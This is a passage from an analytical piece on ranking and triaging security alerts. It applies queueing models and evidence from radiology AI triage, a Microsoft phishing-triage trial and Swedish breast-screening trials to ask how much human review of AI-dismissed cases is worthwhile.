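The order of the agents matters as well. AIDA caught 86 of the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt missed, and 132 of the 134 that Direct-Prompt caught. If either agent could escalate an alert, together they would catch 220 of the 225 attacks, or 97.8%. A SOC might instead run Direct-Prompt first and use AIDA only on the alerts it escalates, which would cut the model cost per alert by about three quarters compared with running AIDA on every alert. But AIDA would never check the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt dismissed, so the two agents would catch only 132 attacks, or 58.7%.

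## How alerts are ranked and how long each one waits

An alert that passes every filter still has to wait for an analyst. In a SOC with many detectors, different teams and companies designed the alert scores for different purposes, and the SOC has to use those scores to rank all the waiting alerts in a single order.

### Putting scores on one scale

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its alerts are real, so that 80% of the alerts it scores at 0.8 are real threats. Its scores can then be read as probabilities. If a detector isn't calibrated, a score of 0.8 may mean only that the alert looked more suspicious than one that scored 0.7.

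The simplest way to calibrate a detector is to take past alerts that analysts have investigated, group them by score and count how many in each group were real. If 5% of the alerts that scored about 0.9 were real, the SOC replaces 0.9 with 0.05. Because real threats are rare, this takes a lot of past alerts. If one alert in a group of 50 was real, the true share could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 11%.

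A detector can also lose its calibration when it moves to a new site. El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* that tools trained where a disease is common may raise too many false alarms where it is rare, and need new thresholds. Suppose 20% of the scans in a tool's training data showed a bleed, and a score of 0.8 correctly meant an 80% chance of one. The evidence in a scan with that score raised the odds of a bleed from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. In a clinic where only 2% of scans show a bleed, the same evidence gives a probability of about 25%.

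A well-calibrated detector can still be bad at telling threats from harmless events. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a detector that scores every alert at 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to rank the alerts.

### Ranking by expected harm

Calibrated scores still leave out how much damage each threat could do. A common solution is to multiply the probability that an alert is real by the harm expected if it is, and to rank alerts by the result. If the probabilities are wrong, this can produce a bad order even when the estimates of harm are right. Here are two invented alerts:

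| | Suspicious program on a laptop | Unusual access to a customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Harm if real | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Score × harm | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of past alerts with this score that were real | 5% | 40% |
| Calibrated probability × harm | $2,500 | $40,000 |

The raw scores rank the laptop alert first, even though the database alert is 16 times as important when the scores are calibrated. This mistake matters more if the laptop detector is noisy. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can read 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the laptop detector raises 48 alerts like this one in a day, they fill the shift and the analyst never gets to the database alert.

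Strictly, the harm in this calculation should be the harm that a delay adds. If an intruder has already copied the database and left, reading the alert an hour sooner may prevent little further harm. Medicine has figures for some conditions. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of stroke trials in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of them with less disability. A SOC usually has to make rougher estimates, based on factors such as how important the affected machine is.

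The best order also depends on how long each alert takes to handle. If harm builds up at a steady rate while an alert waits, analysts can minimise total expected harm by dividing each alert's expected harm per hour of delay by its handling time and starting with the highest result. A ten-minute check can therefore come before a two-hour investigation of a somewhat more serious alert.

### The cut-off and what happens below it

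The analysts' capacity then sets the cut-off. In the earlier example, the filter escalates 509 alerts a day. Three analysts who can each read 48 alerts would read the top 144. If one of them is ill, the other two would read only the top 96, and an alert ranked 120th would no longer be read.

A low rank merely delays a threat when someone eventually reads everything in the queue, as in a hospital where radiologists read every scan. In a SOC that never returns to unread alerts, a rank below the cut-off has the same effect as a dismissal, which removes the alert from the queue. Carrying unread alerts over doesn't help if more keep arriving than analysts can handle, because the backlog grows without limit.

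### How long a ranked alert waits

Suppose one analyst can handle an average of 10 alerts an hour and an average of 9 arrive. The analyst is busy 90% of the time. Alerts sometimes arrive close together or take longer than usual, and with so little spare time the analyst is slow to catch up. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour, μ the number the analyst can handle per hour, and ρ = λ/μ the share of time the analyst is busy, the average wait in order of arrival is

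W = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.9 / (10 − 9) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes.

Now suppose that a filter flags some alerts, and the analyst always takes a flagged alert next if one is waiting. Let ρ₁ be the share of the analyst's time that flagged alerts take up. A new alert first has to wait for the analyst to finish the current one, which takes an average of W₀ = ρ/μ, or 5.4 minutes. The average waits are then:

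- flagged alerts: W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
- all other alerts: W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

| Alerts flagged per hour (of 9) | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged | Average over all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54 min | 54 min |
| 1 | 5.4 / 0.9 = 6 min | 5.4 / (0.9 × 0.1) = 60 min | 54 min |
| 6 | 5.4 / 0.4 = 13.5 min | 5.4 / (0.4 × 0.1) = 135 min | 54 min |

The last column never changes, because ranking only moves waiting time from some alerts to others. Flagging one alert in nine is worthwhile, since it shortens that alert's wait by 48 minutes and lengthens the wait for each of the others by six. If the filter flags six of the nine, the flagged alerts wait more than twice as long as when only one is flagged, and the other three wait well over two hours. Under the same assumptions, hiring a second analyst would help more than any ranking, cutting the average wait for all alerts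 to about a minute and a half.

A real threat that the filter fails to flag waits with the harmless alerts. Thompson and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore calculate the average wait for real cases as

recall × wait if flagged + (1 − recall) × wait if not flagged.

Catching more threats can slow the response to the average threat. If the filter flags one alert an hour and has 95% recall, real threats wait an average of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.7 minutes. If the SOC raises recall to 99% by flagging six alerts an hour, the average rises to 14.7 minutes, and the threats that the filter still misses wait 135 minutes instead of 60.

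### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that alerts arrive randomly and independently, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alerts are quick to handle and a few take much longer. It also assumes that flagged and unflagged alerts take equally long on average, and that the analyst finishes each alert before starting another.

Security alerts often break the first assumption. One attack at the Illinois supercomputing centre produced 1,101 alerts, and a burst like that makes waits longer just when an attack is under way. Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. If every alert took exactly six minutes, all the waits in the table would be half as long, but a few investigations that lasted all day would make them much longer.

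The analyst could also set aside the current alert whenever a flagged one arrives. With one flagged alert an hour, this would cut the average wait for flagged alerts from 6 minutes to 40 seconds and add about 40 seconds to the average wait for the others. The formula leaves out the time analysts lose when they switch tasks and any effect the order has on how carefully they check each alert.

Thompson and colleagues made this assumption about interruptions when they modelled a radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. They gave the AI tool 95% recall and had it wrongly flag 11% of scans without the disease, the averages for 82 FDA-cleared tools. The tool cut the average wait for patients with the disease, who made up 10% of the total, by 36 minutes from 40. If the radiologist were busy only 30% of the time, the wait without the tool would be about four minutes,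 so the tool could save little time. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the method could also be used for AI that prioritises cybersecurity threats.

### What happened when hospitals reordered scans

Radiology offers the best real-world test, because many hospitals have installed tools that check images for one urgent condition. Some tools move suspicious scans up the worklist, and others only notify the radiologist. Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of these tools in 2025. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reordering cut turnaround time by 43.7% and notifications cut it by 7.6%. The average saving ranged from 4.3 minutes for bleeding in the brain to 29.7 minutes for chest diseases.

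The hospitals that reordered scans may have differed in other ways from those that used notifications, so the gap may not be due entirely to the method. But reordering also worked better in a test within one department at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. Pop-up notifications about possible brain bleeds had no effect on waits there, while reordering cut them from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per scan, according to Health Imaging. A notification doesn't change the queue, so it helps only if the radiologist chooses to read the flagged scan out of order.

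The results of another before-and-after study fit the queueing model well. A tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs moved 12.7% of scans to the top of the list. The average wait for patients who had a clot fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, and the time radiologists spent reading each scan did not change, as Health Imaging also reported.

Time savings can be far larger where scans normally wait for days. In one cancer hospital, the median time to diagnose clots that doctors had not been looking for fell from 7,714 minutes (more than five days) to 87 minutes. El Rai and colleagues, who describe this study, found no randomised trial of worklist AI across several hospitals, and note that gains at one site often do not carry over to another.

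Some large reductions in turnaround time come mainly from changes other than ranking. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later with an AI-ranked list. Average turnaround fell by 90.6% overall and by 89.4% for normal X-rays. The AI put normal X-rays last, so they should have waited longer if only the order had changed. In the second round, the AI also drafted the reports, and the median time to write one fell from two minutes to about half a minute.

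The ranking probably had some effect. Turnaround time for critical X-rays was 86% of that for normal ones in the first round and 47% in the second, although only 28 X-rays were critical.

### Patients the AI wrongly puts last

The average wait can fall while a few patients wait dangerously long. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) measured this in a simulation based on a university hospital in Hamburg. The simulation used arrival and reporting times from 1,408 real examinations and covered 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays. The AI looked for eight findings and ranked each X-ray by the most urgent one it detected, with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) ranked first.

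The table gives the time in minutes until the report was finished:

| Order of the worklist | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI that misses 18% of collapsed lungs | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI that misses 5% | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI that misses 18%, with a maximum waiting time | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
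| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

The AI more than halved the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung, but the longest wait rose from 15 hours to almost 20. Making the AI more sensitive did not shorten the longest wait. It cut the number of missed patients by almost three quarters, but the AI still missed some, and the longest wait depends on a single patient. The more sensitive AI also wrongly flagged 20% of X-rays without a collapsed lung, up from 5%, which put more people ahead of any patient it missed.

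A maximum waiting time worked better. Once an X-ray had waited for a set time, it moved to the front of the list whatever the AI had found. This removed most of the extra delay in the worst case and added only three minutes to the average wait for X-rays showing collapsed lungs.

Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the limit brought the longest wait for a collapsed lung back to the current standard. This slightly overstates the result, because the longest wait was 979 minutes, still 10% longer than when cases were handled in order of arrival. For the other seven findings, the longest wait was 40% to 50% longer.

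A limit on waiting time cannot guarantee that an X-ray is read by a certain time, because an X-ray that reaches the limit may have to queue behind others that have also reached it. If the limit is too short, nearly everything gets top priority and the ranking has little effect. In the example with nine alerts an hour, a third of alerts would wait more than an hour even if analysts took them in order of arrival, so a one-hour limit would override much of the ranking.

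A gentler method is to raise an alert's priority as it waits. If every alert gains five points an hour, one that starts at 10 will rank level with a new one that starts at 40 after six hours. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulation in which Annarumma and colleagues ordered 15,887 X-rays by both predicted urgency and time already waited. The average delay for critical X-rays fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. The AI ranked one X-ray as normal because it missed a patch of diseased lung behind the heart, but under this rule such an X-ray still moves up the list over time.

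### Several AI tools in one queue

A hospital may run several of these single-condition tools on the same worklist. In another FDA study, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects patients whose condition has no tool. They modelled three emergencies: a blocked large artery in the brain, a subdural bleed and a subarachnoid bleed. In the model, they ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, the subarachnoid bleed second and the subdural bleed third. Only the subarachnoid bleed had no tool.

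The hospital could treat all flagged scans as one group, or read scans flagged for a blocked artery before those flagged for a subdural bleed. The table below shows waiting times calculated from the formulas, using the study's settings for one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, takes an average of 30 minutes per scan and finishes each scan before starting the next.

| Condition | AI tool | Average wait without AI | All flagged scans in one group | Blocked arteries first |
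|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | Yes | 120 min | 38 min | 34 min |
| Subarachnoid bleed | No | 120 min | 139 min | 140 min |
| Subdural bleed | Yes | 120 min | 37 min | 38 min |

Patients with a subarachnoid bleed wait about 20 minutes longer than they would without AI, and more than 100 minutes longer than patients with a less urgent bleed. Neither tool was built to find this condition, so neither has made an error. An evaluation of only the two targeted conditions would show much shorter waits and no harm. The same could happen in a SOC if an agent could raise the priority of cloud alerts while Mac alerts kept their default priority.

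False alarms can partly offset the delay, because the subdural tool reads the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeds and flags some of those patients by mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues found that with enough false alarms, patients with subarachnoid bleeds save time, but patients with subdural bleeds lose some of their advantage.

A more reliable solution is to add a tool for the missing condition. If the new tool were as accurate as the subdural tool and all flagged scans formed one group, the average wait for a subarachnoid bleed would fall from 139 minutes to 39. Patients with the other two conditions would wait two or three minutes longer. The wait for scans that no tool flags would rise from 147 minutes to 157, so each new tool adds to the delay for any urgent condition that still has no tool.

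## How a prioritised queue changes what analysts examine

A 2025 experiment at Microsoft suggests that analysts check some alerts more carefully than others, whereas the queueing formulas assume equal care regardless of an alert's position in the queue or its label. The experiment tested an AI agent that triages emails employees have reported as phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware.

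### How the trial worked

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft 25 emails each and asked them to mark each one as malicious or not. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- **No AI (52 analysts):** the emails came in random order.
- **Order and verdicts (56):** the emails that the agent judged malicious came first, and analysts saw each verdict with a short explanation.
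- **Order only (59):** the emails came in the same kind of order, but the analysts did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would react to them. Each queue held one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. To make the false verdicts believable, Bono used explanations the agent had written for similar emails. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one.

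The agent correctly judged the other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless. It therefore appeared to have 80% precision and recall, close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for each malicious email caught and one for each harmless email cleared.

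### Where the productivity gain comes from

Bono calculated the best-known result, that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, for a policy called "resolve-benign", which the product uses. Under this policy, the agent closes every email it judges harmless, and analysts read only the rest. In the trial, all three groups read all 25 emails, and none worked that fast.

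Most of the gain is simple arithmetic. If 11.8% of emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, an analyst without AI has to read about 8.5 emails for each malicious one. An analyst who reads only what a perfect agent flags has to read one. The gain is smaller when malicious emails are more common or the agent makes mistakes:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Gain with a perfect agent | Gain with 80% precision and recall |
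|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Bono attributes between 78% and 87% of the gain to leaving the dismissed emails unread, and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

When analysts read the whole queue, the agent saved little time. Those who saw its verdicts took 50.5 minutes on average and those without AI took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts who saw verdicts caught only about 1.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI.

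Analysts who saw verdicts divided their time differently. They spent 53% longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) Bono concludes that analysts used the verdicts to decide which emails to examine more closely. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because most of this group's malicious emails came at the start, when analysts were still getting used to the task. Bono doesn't report the order-only group's times, which would help to settle this.

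The reported 77% improvement in accuracy is a rise in the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, which also assumes a perfect agent that closes the harmless emails. If the agent had 80% recall, analysts would catch 88% of the malicious emails it passed on, so overall recall would be 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, compared with 79% for analysts without AI.

After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by four percentage points, a change that is not statistically significant, and infers that the productivity gain came without any loss of protection. The trial was too small to support that inference. Judging by the reported p-value, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about eight.

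Microsoft's marketing made a stronger claim. In *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Pinkston (2025) announced the product's general release and said that it "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", omitting "per minute". An increase that large is impossible for a fixed set of emails, since analysts without AI already caught 79% of the malicious ones. The announcement also left out what happened when the agent was wrong.

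### What a wrong "harmless" verdict did

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of those without AI. In numbers of people, that is about 26 of 56 against nine of 52. The table shows how often analysts marked each kind of email as malicious:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Marked malicious, no AI | Marked malicious, verdict shown |
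|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |

"Malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts did not accept them without checking. But the trial might not have detected a moderate effect, and the harmless emails deliberately mislabelled as malicious seem to have looked suspicious anyway, since analysts without AI flagged 48% of them.

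"Harmless" verdicts had a large effect in both directions. They prevented many false alarms and caused many misses. One way to separate skill from caution is the measure d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use for detection tasks:

d′ = z(share of malicious emails flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means that people are better at telling the two kinds of email apart. The analysts' d′ for these emails was about 1.3 without AI and about 1.2 with a "harmless" verdict. These rough figures, from group averages, suggest that the verdict did little to analysts' ability to tell the emails apart and mainly made them demand more evidence before flagging one.

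Some of that deference was a sensible response to the scoring. Flagging an email earned four points if it was malicious, and leaving it earned one point if it was harmless, so flagging scored better on average only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. Bono had told analysts that only 5% of "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, so they needed fairly strong evidence to overrule such a verdict. In a SOC with the 1% break-even point from the earlier example, the same deference would be a serious mistake.

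### How far to trust the 46%

Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the comparison rests on 108 decisions. The true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. It is very unlikely to be zero, but a SOC should not plan around the 46% figure.

The trial also can't show how much of the difference came from the verdict. In the sorted queue, the planted miss was the only malicious email among the last 20, and a long run of harmless emails might make anyone less alert. The order-only group read the same kind of sequence without verdicts, but Bono does not report how many planted misses that group caught.

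The session lasted about an hour, and the analysts knew the agent's error rates from the start. Analysts in a real SOC would have to learn those rates over months, and would rarely find out about the threats it missed. They might come to trust the agent more than the people in the trial did, or a few embarrassing errors might make them trust it less.

The planted misses were probably easier to catch than real ones. Bono made them by taking emails that the agent had classified correctly and changing the verdict. An email that really deceives the agent may be better disguised, and people would then miss it more often too, with or without AI.

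Microsoft sells the product it tested, which is a reason for caution about the productivity figures. It is less of a reason to doubt the planted misses, which do not make the product look good. Bono also left out 13 participants who scored below 40%, though this reportedly did not change the overall findings.

### Whether people should read what the agent dismisses

Bono concludes that analysts should not read emails that the triage agent has judged harmless. They mostly agree with that verdict anyway, so reading those emails takes a lot of time and catches few threats.

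Microsoft has built its product this way. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are harmless, and the agent closes them automatically. The company has since extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts. The agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst, according to Microsoft's documentation. The trial did not cover these alerts, for which the evidence is often spread over several logs rather than contained in one email.

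Research outside security gives Microsoft's policy some support. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Microsoft's policy is cruder because it depends on the verdict rather than the agent's confidence.

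The trial can also be read as a case for redesigning human review instead of abolishing it, because review fails where it is most needed. The threats the agent misses are all among the emails it dismisses, and its verdict made analysts less careful with those emails.

The trial's figures give a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 118 emails and dismisses 882, including 24 malicious ones. The SOC could treat those 882 in three ways:

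| Treatment of the 882 dismissed emails | Malicious emails recovered (of 24) | Harmless emails flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts read them and see the verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts read them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

If analysts see the verdicts, they spend about two hours reading for each missed malicious email they recover, compared with about four minutes for each one they find among the emails the agent flagged. That explains why Microsoft considers the reading a poor use of time. But two hours is well spent if the email would have led to a break-in, so the right choice depends on how much harm a miss would do. The figures for the second and third rows are probably optimistic, since real misses are likely to be harder to spot and only 3% of these emails are malicious.

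Analysts catch more attacks when the agent's verdict is hidden, but they also raise more than twice as many false alarms. A compromise is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the agent's. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a similar approach for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI system and then investigate any disagreement. Sánchez cites studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer, but notes that these studies were small or not randomised. The benefit of changing the order, Sánchez says, still needs testing.

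Hospitals have tried a stricter version. In a study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each breast scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. This method lets the AI flag extra scans without giving radiologists a low score that might lead them to dismiss a suspicion. However, it saves no reading time, and saving time is the main reason a SOC buys a triage agent.

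Leaving dismissed alerts unread has another drawback, which the trial could not measure. Microsoft's agent can learn from analysts who correct its verdicts on emails. If analysts open only the emails it flagged, they will correct its false alarms but almost never its misses, so their feedback could gradually make it more likely to dismiss emails.

The loss can be much larger when the agent is less accurate. In a simulation by Canale, analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks. When the system closed the alerts that a language model judged harmless and isolated the machines or users that the model confidently judged malicious, it contained only 17. It acted on those within about nine minutes instead of 29 and cut reviews from 76 a day to six, but it also isolated two harmless machines or users a day. The analysts were simulated, so the test doesn't measure how carefully real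 people would read 76 alerts a day.

### Graded review in Swedish breast screening

An organisation can use graded review, which here means matching the amount of human attention to the risk, instead of reading every case or leaving the dismissed ones unread. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women.

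European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The researchers randomly assigned half the women to this standard screening and half to AI-supported screening, in which a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The scores sorted the scans well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported these results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

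| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before switching the marks on. Lång and colleagues wanted low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss cancers. They were deliberately using the same kind of shift that the "harmless" verdicts caused in Microsoft's trial. They also warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

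Over the whole trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening in the AI group also detected 29% more cancers (338 against 262), with almost the same number of false positives.

### What the final results showed

More cancers found at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. For that, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the results in January 2026:

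| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it did. It is therefore safe to conclude that adding AI support and removing the second reader for most scans did not cause many more misses. News reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could be due to chance. The plausible range is from 35% fewer cases to 18% more.

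The increase in recall was statistically significant. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Many were small invasive tumours, and finding them early may prevent advanced disease, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have needed treatment.

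The trial tested graded review, risk scores and marks on the images together, so it can't show what graded review achieves by itself. The increase in cancers found more likely came from the scores and marks, because removing a second reader does not help anyone find more cancers. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's scans to find out how the scores changed radiologists' decisions.

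A Spanish trial tested a policy closer to Microsoft's. Elías-Cabot and colleagues used the same version of Transpara on 31,301 women's scans, but their AI strategy treated low-risk scans as normal without a human reading them. These made up 64% of the total, or 19,917 scans, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this strategy detected about 15% more cancers than standard reading and called back nearly 15% more women for further tests. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy missed and standard reading caught. A SOC could test an agent the same way before letting it close alerts.

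### Why the results may not carry over to security

Breast screening started with two readers per scan, so it could drop one and still have every scan read. Most SOCs can't review every alert even once. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, whereas an analyst handles about six alerts, so a SOC would usually have to leave its lowest-priority alerts unreviewed.

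A mammogram also contains most of the evidence the reader needs, and tumours do not adapt to the scoring, whereas attackers can test their emails and programs against security products and adjust them until they pass. If nobody examined low-scoring alerts, attackers would have a strong reason to aim for low scores.

Swedish researchers could count the missed cancers because patients develop symptoms and a national system records the diagnosis, but a SOC may never learn of an intrusion it missed. The trial was limited to one fixed version of one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports. Companies, however, often change the language model behind a triage agent, and ALERT-BENCH showed how much that can change what the agent misses.

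A SOC could still use the principle on a smaller scale by reading only the dismissals the agent was least certain about. Suppose half of the 24 malicious emails among the 882 dismissed are in the least certain 10%. Analysts who read those 88 emails without seeing the agent's verdicts would need about three and a half hours and would recover about ten attacks. Reading all 882 with the verdicts shown would take 26 hours and recover 13.

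The assumption that half the misses are in that 10% is invented, and the estimate depends on it. Transpara's scores would easily meet that standard, since 85% of the cancers found in the AI group were among the 7% of scans that scored 10. A language model's confidence ratings may not meet it. If the rating were the same for every alert, as with Canale's small models, the 88 emails would be no better than a random selection, and analysts would recover about two attacks in the same three and a half hours.

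## Why people stop checking a filter that is usually right

Having analysts read a sample of dismissed alerts helps only if they read carefully, and people tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable. Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this problem. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and automation bias means giving its verdict more weight than the other evidence justifies.

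Suppose a triage agent marks a login as harmless. An analyst who closes the alert without opening the logs may be complacent. An analyst shows automation bias if they open the logs, see that the login came from a country where the company has no staff, and still close the alert because the agent marked it harmless. More time might help the complacent analyst, but not the biased one, who has already seen the evidence.

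*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that attention plays a central role in both complacency and bias. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, the equivalent of dismissing an alert in a SOC.

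### Trusting an alarm and trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when it gives a warning, from reliance on it, which means not acting as long as it gives none. An analyst complies with a triage filter by treating an escalated alert as a likely threat and relies on it by leaving a dismissed alert alone.

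Ideally, compliance would depend on the filter's precision, and reliance would depend on its negative predictive value. False alarms lower precision, which gives people a reason to take escalations less seriously. Misses lower the negative predictive value, which gives them a reason to doubt dismissals. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts a day, doubling the filter's false-positive rate would cut its precision from 1.9% to 0.9% and leave its negative predictive value almost unchanged. Doubling the miss rate would double the number of threats among the dismissed alerts but barely change the filter's precision.

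Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that compliance and reliance are distinct but related. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses mainly reduced reliance. Frequent false alarms may convince people that a tool is generally unreliable.

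Analysts in a SOC see the filter's false alarms every day but rarely learn of its misses. They will therefore find out quickly if they trust its escalations too much, but may never discover the same mistake with its dismissals.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

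For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose routine kept changing.

The result isn't limited to very reliable systems, since the constant-reliability group included people whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions. Predictability seems to have mattered more than a good record. Competition for attention also mattered. In a second experiment, participants had only the monitoring task and caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

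This suggests that a SOC should assign the review of dismissed alerts as a separate task and not expect analysts to fit it in between investigations. However, participants saw the simulator's routine fail many times in an hour, so the experiment can't show how people behave when failures are weeks apart, as they may be with a good triage agent.

### Why people miss rare threats

Even without automation, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

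Experts show the same effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had breast-screening specialists read the same cancer cases in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where few scans show cancer, and 12% in a test where cancers were common.

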